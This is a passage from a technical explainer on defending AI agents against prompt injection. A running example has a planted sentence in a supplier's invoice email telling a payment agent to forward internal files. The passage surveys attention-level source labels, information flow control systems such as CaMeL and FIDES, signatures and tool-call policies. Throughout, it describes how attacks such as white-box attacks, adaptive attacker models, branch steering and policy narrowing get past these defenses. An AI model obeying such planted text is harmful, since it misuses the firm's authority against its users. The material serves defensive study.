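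Suppose the invoice agent is about to write the payment's account number, and consider only three tokens in its context. The model turns scores into weights by taking *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The scores here are invented. The bias of −4 is also invented, because Zhang and colleagues don't publish their starting value.

| Token | Level | Score | Weight | Score with bias | Weight with bias |
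|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pay", in the employee's request | 2 | 2 | 21.2% | 2 | 93.6% |
| account number, in the email | 3 | 3 | 57.6% | −1 | 4.7% |
| "forward", in the planted sentence | 3 | 2 | 21.2% | −2 | 1.7% |

The bias nearly removes both the planted command and the account number. It reduces their weights by the same proportion before the final division, so the account number still gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the command. The bias can't favor facts over commands within the same level. Unlike a hard mask, it never reduces the weights to zero, and an attacker who found words with a score 4 points higher would cancel it out.

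### Training and results

Zhang and colleagues adapted four existing models in two stages. The first stage adjusted the models to the new components, using 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions, math and code. The second stage used 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contained an attack. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models without the source components.

The table shows attack success rates on PI-Attack, a set of 8,256 classification tasks unlike those in the training data. The last two columns show how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's, after correcting for length. A score of 50 percent means the two were equally good.

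| Model | Attacks: original | Attacks: control | Attacks: with source levels | Preferred: control | Preferred: with source levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 33.79% | 13.90% | 0.05% | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.83% | 3.74% | 0.00% | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.58% | 17.77% | 0.03% | 28.0% | 42.7% |

On two other unfamiliar test sets, no attack succeeded against any of the adapted models. On SEP, the benchmark that the second training stage was based on, 0.5 to 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded, about the same as for the control models. So the source components helped mainly with unfamiliar attacks.

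The researchers also ran two white-box attacks on Llama-3-8B. One succeeded in 50.7 percent of cases against the original model, 3.2 percent against the control and 1.4 percent against the adapted model. The other succeeded in 48.4, 19.7 and 1.6 percent of cases, respectively. Both attacks searched for wording that would work across many examples, and wording tailored to a single case might succeed more often. The researchers did not test the attack by Pandya and colleagues, which aims to raise the same scores that the bias lowers.

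Nearly all the protection comes from the bias. Switching it off in the finished Llama model raised the attack success rate on SEP to 72.0 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the original model. This is probably because the bias had hidden the planted commands during training, so the model never had to learn to resist them. Skipping the first training stage hardly changed the attack results, but the judge then preferred the adapted models' answers only 18 to 29 percent of the time.

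The way the researchers assigned the labels makes these results less impressive. In the second training stage and the SEP test, they marked only the planted command as untrusted and left the document around it at level 2. An application that could identify the command that precisely could just delete it. A real mail tool would more likely mark the whole email as untrusted, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design would then suppress legitimate content as thoroughly as an attack. The preference scores don't measure this problem, because they come from ordinary requests rather than questions about untrusted documents.

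### A separate setting for each attention head

Each layer of a model runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and different heads do different jobs. Zhang and colleagues use the same bias table for all heads. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (*Heads of Security*, 2026) instead let each head learn how much attention to give untrusted text. Heads involved in following instructions can then give an email little attention while others still extract facts from it.

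Zhang and colleagues tested whether this flexibility matters by reducing attention to untrusted text equally in every head of gpt-oss-20b. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as banking, reducing the text's relative weight to about 4 percent of normal brought attack success below 0.4 percent, but the agent completed only 22.6 percent of its tasks. With learned settings, it completed 59.6 percent, and 1.1 percent of attacks succeeded. The comparison somewhat favors the learned settings, because the team retrained the model to work with them.

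Shilov and colleagues also trained a language model to write attacks that adapt to their target. The best attackers trained this way succeeded 97 percent of the time against the original gpt-oss-20b, 85 percent against a SecAlign version and 10 percent against the researchers' own model. A standard set of fixed attacks had a success rate of zero against all three. White-box attacks still broke the researchers' model, but needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50 percent success rate.

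The method can also make models worse at their tasks. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B completed 18.3 percent of its tasks with the new settings, down from 33.7 percent. A model that attends less to an attack is also less likely to report it. When gpt-oss-20b had to summarize emails and report planted instructions, it reported only 3.1 percent of them, down from 11.0 percent.

### What each method would do with the invoice

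The methods differ in what an outsider can forge, how much of the model they retrain, and whether they leave the facts usable.

| Method | Can an outsider forge the label? | What training changes | Can the model still use facts in untrusted text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ and SecAlign | only if a reserved token gets past the filter | some or all of the model's weights | yes |
| Segment embeddings | no | all weights, plus one vector per source | yes |
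| ASIDE | no | all weights | yes in single exchanges |
| Vectors at every layer | no | some or all weights, plus the vectors | yes in single exchanges |
| Provenance-Aware Transformers | no | the model and its source components, in two stages | barely, if the whole document is at level 3 |
| Heads of Security | no | only the heads' settings: 46,080 numbers in a 70-billion-parameter model | yes, with some loss on agent tasks |

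None of these methods requires training a model from scratch, but retraining can have side effects. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the model largely lost the ability to call tools. On math problems that each followed a worked example, the original Llama-3.3-70B solved 93.7 percent and the SecAlign version solved 2.0 percent. The SecAlign version often answered the example instead of the question. Changing only the heads' settings avoided both problems, perhaps because the model can't learn many unintended habits when training changes so few numbers.

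Nobody has published a test of these methods on a case like the invoice, but their designs suggest that with most of them, the agent could read the bank details and would usually ignore the planted sentence. The designs also suggest that these methods, like other defenses against planted instructions, would not stop the agent from accepting a false account number.

If the email were labeled level 3 under Provenance-Aware Transformers, the agent would have little access to the account number, whether true or false, so it probably couldn't pay the invoice. At level 2, the agent could use the bank details but could also follow the planted sentence. The firm could use a separate program to extract the amount and account number and put only those at level 2. This would keep the planted sentence out of level 2, but a false account number would get a trusted label.

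### Use in deployed models

Reserved role tokens are standard in deployed models, including Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Pandya and colleagues describe OpenAI's instruction hierarchy as a closed system that works on the same principles as StruQ and SecAlign. The 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model is openly available. Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-20b have no built-in source bias in their attention, so Shilov and colleagues could add one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not made public whether their leading commercial models use segment embeddings, rotations or attention biases.

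### Labels have to be right before they reach the model

All these methods assume that the application supplies correct labels. Zhang and colleagues state that the attacker has no control over how the application assigns labels, and Shilov and colleagues note that their method doesn't decide which sources are trusted. When a harness relabels an attacker's text as a user message, a model that respects labels more strictly will follow that text more reliably.

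The model's own output creates a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues put this output at level 1, and Shilov and colleagues normally treat it as trusted. When the invoice agent copies an account number from the email into its notes, the copy therefore gets a more trusted label than the original.

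## Tracking provenance outside the model

An account number should not become more trusted just because the invoice agent copied it into its notes. The harness can prevent this by keeping its own record of where each value came from and attaching that record to every copy. Computer scientists call this approach information flow control, and they worked out its rules decades before language models existed.

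### Denning's rule for combining labels

Ordinary access controls restrict who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards, so a program that may read a secret file can copy it into a public one. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed giving every piece of data a security class and defining which classes it may flow into. Public information may flow into a secret file, but not the other way round. When a program computes a result from several inputs, the result gets the lowest class that all the inputs may flow into, so a summary of one public and one secret document is secret.

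Denning's examples concern secrecy, but the rule works for trust as well. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use integrity labels, which mark how far a source may influence an agent's actions. The simplest version has two, *T* for trusted and *U* for untrusted. If a function *f* computes a result from the inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the label *L* of the result is

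> *L*(*f*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*)) = *L*(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*xₙ*)

The operation ⊔, called the join, gives *U* if any of the labels is *U*, and *T* otherwise. A result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. The rule applies regardless of what the function does, so even a harmless summary of an untrusted email is labeled *U*.

Denning also saw that information can flow without anyone copying it, and called this an implicit flow. Suppose *b* starts out as one, and a program contains the instruction "if *a* is zero, set *b* to zero". Anyone who later looks at *b* learns whether *a* was zero, even if the program left *b* unchanged.

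### The invoice under the rule

Suppose the firm adds a policy that the agent may pay money or forward files only through a trusted call. If one model handles the whole job in one context, the labels develop as follows:

1. The firm's rules and the employee's request are both trusted, so the context has the label *T* ⊔ *T* = *T*.
2. The model calls the mail tool. The call comes from a trusted context, so it is trusted too.
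3. The email arrives. The sender field is trusted because the mail service has checked it. The amount, the bank details and the planted sentence are untrusted. The context now has the label *T* ⊔ *U* = *U*.
4. If the model obeys the planted sentence, its call to forward the files has the label *U*, and the harness blocks it.
5. If the model tries to pay the invoice, that call also has the label *U*, and the harness blocks it as well.

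The rule blocks the attack without needing to detect it, but it also blocks the payment. The harness can't trace which parts of the email influenced the model's output, so it has to treat the output as influenced by all of them. Paying the invoice requires keeping the untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

### CaMeL writes the plan before the email arrives

Willison suggested in 2023 that developers split an agent into two models, one that acts and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planning model sees the user's request but no emails or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

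```
email   = find_email("invoice from the printing company")
invoice = ask_reader(email, "amount and account number")
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The second line calls the reading model, which has no tools. This model receives the email and returns the two values in a fixed format. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

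The planted sentence reaches only the reading model, and the program has no line that forwards files. The sentence can still influence the values the reading model returns, such as the account number. Separating the models therefore protects the choice of actions, but the policy has to protect the data used in those actions.

A policy for payments is hard to get right. One sample policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This would block payment of every invoice that arrives by email. A better policy for this firm would allow the payment if the account number matches the one on file for the printing company, but someone would have to write that policy and keep the file correct.

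The planning model also has to write code for results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that developers have to add the exact format of each tool's output to the tool descriptions. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the output itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that when one agent hands a job to another, the extended system sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels. This addresses the fault that He and colleagues exploited, where the harness presented an attacker's text to a subagent as a user's request.

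### FIDES hides untrusted text in variables

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft call their system FIDES. Its planner works step by step like an ordinary agent, but the harness checks the label of everything a tool returns. If a piece of data would make the context less trusted, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. In the invoice case, the planner would receive the sender's address and a placeholder for the email's body, so its context would remain trusted.

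The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a second model with no tools extract the account number into a new variable. When the planner proposes the payment, the call is trusted but the account number is not. A policy can treat the two separately. For a message, it might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

Some decisions depend on what the hidden text contains. The planner may inspect the variable holding that text, but this makes its context untrusted and restricts what it can do next. As a compromise, the second model can answer with only a yes or no, or with one option from a fixed list. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, which is too little to contain an attacker's instruction. A policy may therefore let the planner act on such an answer, although an attacker could still make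 the answer wrong.

FIDES also keeps a list of who may read each piece of data, and text that draws on two documents may go only to people on both lists. This would stop the agent from forwarding internal files to an outside address even if its context were fully trusted.

The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove concerns secrecy and is called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the firm's data that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. Let *g* be the effect on the data of any sequence of steps that the agent takes. Then

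> if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

where ≈ means that the outsider can't tell the two apart. The agent therefore can't copy a secret to a place where the outsider can see it. But the formula compares the same steps on different data, so it doesn't cover what the outsider might learn from which steps the agent chose. That would be an implicit flow in Denning's sense. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read a secret. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, and it doesn't cover whether an account number is genuine.

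### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The first three rows of the table show the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The last row shows the percentage of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads while working.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
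|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no defense | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Tasks whose steps depend on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

The undefended agent completed an average of 84 percent of its tasks across the four settings, and FIDES completed 50 percent. Hiding text in variables let FIDES complete some of the tasks that labels alone would have blocked. The exception was travel, where the policies blocked little and the variables mostly caused the model to make mistakes.

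There were 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent. With policies on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the ordinary agent with labels. With policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions it found there.

The zero may not hold outside the benchmark. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, and a real firm wouldn't have a list of the attacks it will face. The attacks were also fixed. FIDES doesn't try to recognize attacks, so clever wording helps an attacker less against it than against the trained defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. But an attacker who knows the system could look for a mislabeled field or a gap in a policy.

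Some of the recent figures for CaMeL come from developers of competing systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack. Two rival defenses each completed 59, though a few attacks succeeded against them. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed about 40 percent of its tasks. Developers have little reason to tune a competitor's system, so CaMeL might do somewhat better in tests run by its own developers.

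Much of CaMeL's drop in completed tasks comes from its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning the policies on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. The paper's own agent, Randori, always enforces its labels, yet it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the loss is shrinking but still substantial. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo in the same software. The agent completed 33.2 percent of its tasks with the FIDES policy and 62.5 percent with a newer policy based on data provenance. With only AgentDojo's built-in defense, which has a model select the tools a task needs before the work starts, the agent completed 83.7 percent. The newer policy reduced the gap from this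 figure from about 50 to 21 percentage points. The built-in defense gives weaker protection, though, and let 20 attacks through in Costa and colleagues' tests.

Better models help too. With its policies off, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points fewer when both used OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers. Both models are now old, and current ones probably handle variables even better. But even a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

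### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

The banking tasks that FIDES failed often asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. The planner has to read the file to know what to do, but after reading it, the planner is no longer allowed to make payments. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, but for the user, the agent has failed at an ordinary office task.

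*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a planning model can prepare for several possibilities. It adapts CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action. In the adapted CaMeL, the planning model never sees the screen and writes a complete plan with a branch for each situation that might arise. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is in the way.

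Plans for computer use contained 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches on average, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues ran the computer-use plans on 109 tasks from the benchmark OSWorld that an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. A single plan succeeded in 28 percent of these tasks. When the agent could try five plans, at least one succeeded in 57 percent. The researchers use the second figure to say that their design retains up to 57 percent of the original performance. This assumes that someone can tell which of the five plans worked, and that the agent can undo the actions of earlier plans, which it can't do if it has sent a payment.

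The adapted CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The adapted FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

An attacker still can't add an action to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to the advertiser's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to check the first model's reading of the screen, but attacks got past both checks. They didn't use CaMeL's policies, which depend on what an action means. A policy can allow or block a call to "pay" based on the recipient, but the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do.

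Two other projects try to complete tasks that a policy would otherwise block. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan before it runs, so that the planning model can revise a plan that breaks a rule instead of getting stuck halfway. Their checker also handles rules about the whole plan, such as requiring an agent that opens a security incident to close it eventually. *APPA* (2026) keeps Denning's strict rule but searches for a permitted way to continue after the harness blocks a call. Neither can help if every way to reach the user's goal depends on trusting the file.

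### Labels that spread to everything

Under Denning's rule, combining data can never make it more trusted. The label *U* therefore tends to spread during a long job, which researchers call label creep. Suppose one in ten tool results is untrusted and every result goes into one context. After 20 calls, the chance that the context is still trusted is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread among several agents that share a job. Without using a language model, they ran randomly generated tasks, usually of 20 tool calls, on simulated networks of agents. Some networks had a standard layout, such as a ring or a star, and others had random connections. An agent that receives labeled information keeps the label for the rest of the task. The labels mark sensitive data,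 but the same rule applies to untrusted data.

With five working agents and four sensitive tool calls, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents contact each other directly, because the central agent picks up labels from everyone and passes them on. Using more agents slowed the spread, since each has a separate context. But if every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped.

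No layout stopped the spread completely, partly because Gregory and colleagues included no way to lower a label once an agent had it. Real systems will sometimes need to lower labels, and each time they do, an attacker's text could become trusted. If an employee has to approve each change, for example, she may soon approve them without reading.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to avoid unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call and keeping only their labels. In a test with a policy like that of FIDES, it blocked all 34 malicious calls and removed more label creep than most of the alternatives. With only 34 calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8 percent. Estimating influence also replaces a strict rule with a statistical one, so the harness can no longer guarantee that untrusted data had no effect.

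### Influence that tracking misses

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an attacker's text can influence an agent without leaving an obvious trace. The agent may rewrite the text so that none of the original phrases remain. The text may change which tool the agent chooses without any of it appearing in the call. Or the agent may store the text in one session and use it days later in another, after the harness has discarded the text's labels.

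Their program, NeuroTaint, reads an agent's log after the fact and reconstructs which sources influenced the agent's calls. For each consequential call, it first looks for earlier text with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it assesses whether the agent would still have made the call if a suspicious source had contained something neutral. It also saves the record of sources with stored memories so that it can trace those sources' influence in later sessions.

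Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint had an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows that a system finds, of 0.928, and FIDES had 0.522. But the researchers designed the scenarios around the three kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for, and they seem to understate FIDES by treating it as a check on labels and known paths between tools. Under the FIDES rules that Costa and colleagues describe, a planner that has read an untrusted web page has an untrusted context. The harness should therefore block a consequential call however the model rewrites the page or chooses its tools, although this strictness causes label creep.

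The third kind of influence is a more serious gap because the harness deletes the label, as it did with the false account number that the agent stored a month earlier. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) specifies a harness that would keep labels on memories, summaries and the text of the model's own tool calls, so that rewriting couldn't remove them. Nobody has measured how well it works in practice. NeuroTaint also covers memories, but it only audits what has already happened, so it wouldn't stop the payment.

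The tracking software can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL, and the first is essentially Denning's example from 1976. When a program's next step depends on a secret, CaMeL adds the secret's label to any value that the program changes as a result. If the program skips the change, CaMeL adds no label, although the unchanged value reveals just as much. The second leak comes from an ordinary loop that runs outside the interpreter and starts a new attempt after a failure. CaMeL doesn't track this loop, so whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough repetitions can reveal all of it.

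Both leaks concern secrets rather than planted instructions, and an attacker would need considerable influence over the program to exploit them. They still show that a guarantee covers only what is tracked. Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language in which every value has a label and the retry loop is part of the tracked program. They proved its security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The software they verified is the harness that calls the model, and the proof allows some leakage through programs that never finish.

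### What a signature establishes

The systems described so far rely on labels that the harness assigns and stores internally. When text passes between companies or separate programs, the receiver needs a way to check the label, such as a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short value from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If even one character of the text changes, the check fails.

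*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) applies this to the instructions that agents pass to one another. Each signed prompt *P* has five parts:

> *P* = (text, id, parent, policy, *σ*)

The policy lists what the prompt permits, *σ* is the signature, and the parent is the prompt from which an agent derived this one. A derived prompt may add restrictions but never remove any. Suppose the employee's request permits one payment to the printing company. If the main agent hands the job to a subagent, the subagent can follow the chain of signatures back to her request, and no prompt in the chain can permit more than she did. An attacker could still influence the wording of a derived prompt, but only within those limits.

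*Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses separate signing keys for different kinds of source, such as a user's explicit statement or a verified tool call. It offers no way to sign the model's own prose or text from untrusted tools, so neither can pass as a confirmed statement. It also issues a signed receipt for each tool call, which includes the arguments and a hash of the output. A receipt can show that a tool returned a certain account number, but not that the number is correct.

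Signatures are still rare in deployed agents. *HDP* (2026), which proposes signed records of what a person has authorized an agent to do, cites a 2025 survey in which only one of 30 agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Anthropic signs Claude's private reasoning so that its servers can recognize it when an application sends it back. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this lets the provider check its own output but doesn't let outsiders verify its provenance. Signing also wouldn't help much against the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues placed in other text, because a model that judges by style may mistake that unsigned text for its own reasoning. The harness would have to check signatures and act on the result.

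A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this text. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) treats whether the text is true as a separate question. Similarly, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action while providing no evidence for it, so a complete record of how the agent reached a decision doesn't show that the decision was justified.

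In the invoice case, the attacker has got into the printing company's billing system. If that system signs its invoices, the email with the planted sentence has a valid signature because it did come from that system. An email with a false account number would have one too. To catch the false number, the firm would have to compare it with a record the attacker couldn't change, or call the printing company on a phone number it already had.

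## Checking each action where the tool is called

Just before a payment goes out, ordinary software can compare the account number with the firm's supplier records, regardless of what the agent has read. Checks like this guard against the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf.

### A compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed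 to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the records.

The compiler had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare could have made the compiler reject certain file names, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers might have had a right to write there. The programmers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, which both identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

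The invoice agent is in a similar position. It can open files and send mail because the firm gave it that access, and the attacker planted the sentence to make the agent misuse it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

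In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent this by sending the database their own commands separately from the form's contents, so that it never runs the contents as commands. David C sees no equivalent for a language model, which only predicts the next token from all the text before it. This slightly overstates the problem, because source labels inside a model can give it separate information about who wrote a text. But those labels have reduced attacks without eliminating them, so the practical advice still holds. Developers should assume that an attacker could call the agent's tools directly, and use ordinary software to limit what the calls can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

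### Whose authority the agent uses

In NIST's general model, a subject combines a user, an application and a device. For an agent, the policy decision point needs to know the user, the agent and the task, because each should limit what the agent can do. If *R* is the set of tool calls that each one permits, then

> permitted calls = *R*(user) ∩ *R*(agent) ∩ *R*(task)

If the agent logs in as the employee, it can do everything she can, and its actions look the same as hers in the logs. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents anyway.

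Checking only the agent's permissions causes a different problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

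In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) recommends sending all of an agent's operations through the user's own session, so that the agent can't do more than the user could. This would protect the firewall logs but not the invoice agent's files, because the employee has a right to forward those. Forwarding them is ruled out only because the task is to pay one invoice.

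A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the payee, account and amount. Because these have a fixed format, software can check them against exact rules, which it can't do with the free text of an email. The decision point can also consult the firm's records and, if the harness keeps them, the agent's earlier calls. It can't reliably find out why the model made the call, because an attacker who controls the model's actions may also control any explanation the model gives.

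The harness can hold each call until the decision point approves it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The payment system should therefore enforce the payment limit itself, so that the limit still applies if a call bypasses the harness.

### A policy for the payment tool

Suppose the employee asks the agent to pay the printing company's invoice for $1,840. The firm could use this policy for the task:

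1. Forbid payments of more than $5,000.
2. Forbid payments to any account other than the one on file for the supplier.
3. Allow payments to the printing company.
4. Allow the agent to search and read the employee's mail.
5. Block everything else.

In the honest case, the agent reads the email and calls the payment tool with the printing company's name, its account number and the amount. The harness holds the call and sends it to the decision point with the identities of the employee, the agent and the task. The amount is below the limit, the account matches the one on file, and the third rule allows the payment. The harness then passes the call to the payment system.

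If the planted sentence hijacks the agent, the model calls the tool for forwarding files. No rule allows this call, so the harness blocks it and returns an error message. The agent can still pay the invoice. The wording of the planted sentence doesn't affect the outcome, because the policy applies only to the call.

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,840 to the account on file | allowed | The printing company is an approved payee |
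| Forward internal files to an outside address | blocked | No rule allows it |
| Pay $1,840 to the attacker's account | blocked | The account isn't the one on file |
| Pay $4,840 to the account on file, because the attacker changed the amount | allowed | The amount is below the limit |
| Pay $1,840 to the account on file a second time | allowed | No rule counts payments |

The last two payments are mistakes, although the money would go to the printing company and not directly to the attacker. The firm could prevent the first by comparing the amount with its purchase order. It needs a record of earlier payments or a credential that works only once to prevent the second.

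### Credentials that last for one task

OpenAI describes how an organization can issue credentials for a single task:

1. The employee's request creates a task. The system issues a task token tied to her and to the running agent, which states what the task permits.
2. When the agent needs a tool, the harness or another client exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and action.
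3. The payment system checks the credential and applies its own rules to the call.
4. When the task ends, the temporary permissions expire.

The credentials should stay outside the model's context so an attacker's text can't get the model to reveal them. A credential for one payment to one account would closely resemble Hardy's capability, because it would both identify the recipient and authorize the payment.

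Many current agents instead use a permanent key or a long-lived token that works for anyone who has it. The stolen Drift tokens were of this general kind. Tokens that expired within minutes and covered a single record would have been much less useful to the thieves. NIST also recommends methods that make the sender prove it holds a matching secret key. These methods help against token theft but not against prompt injection.

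Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel the credentials it has already received, so OpenAI advises security teams to stop the agent and cancel its credentials. Neither OpenAI nor NIST reports how much damage such credentials prevent in practice.

### Policies written by a model

A firm can't write a separate policy by hand for every request an employee might make. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the policies and ordinary software enforce them. Their system, also called Progent, works as follows:

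1. Before the agent reads any outside text, the policy model derives an initial policy from the user's request and the available tools.
2. Software checks every tool call against the policy. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a call, the policy model decides whether the policy might need an update. It makes this decision without seeing the result of the call, which may contain an attacker's text. If an update seems necessary, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
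4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can be satisfied, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, then a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

> *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. An attacker who deceives the policy model therefore can't give the agent new permissions without that approval.

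Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, mostly using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates on, every expansion denied | slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The initial policy provides most of the protection, probably because many of the benchmark's requests make clear which tools the agent will need. The 1.0 percent is Progent's main result, but it doesn't show the solver's value, because the researchers approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.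 Handwritten policies reduced the rate to zero, but the people who wrote them had information about the tools that the policy model lacked.

The agent remained about as useful with Progent as without it, whereas systems that track labels on data have prevented agents from completing many of their tasks. Progent is less disruptive because the agent can read an untrusted email and still make a payment that the policy allows. This also makes its guarantee weaker, because an attacker's text in the email can influence the arguments of that payment.

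*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people easily make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that a malicious tool result could cause an update that loosens the policy. The solver addresses the second objection if someone refuses that update.

But a malicious result could also do harm by narrowing the policy. Suppose the initial policy allows a payment to any account, because the employee's request doesn't include the account number. The agent then reads an email that gives the attacker's account number as the supplier's, and the policy model restricts payments to that account. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so it takes effect without approval, and the agent can then pay only the attacker. A fixed rule that checks accounts against the supplier file would prevent this, and Progent lets organizations add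 such rules and give them priority over the model's.

Progent's coverage also depends on how a company installs it. Running it as a proxy between the agent and its tools requires no changes to the agent, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those by adding Progent to the agent's code.

### Taking tools away from an agent

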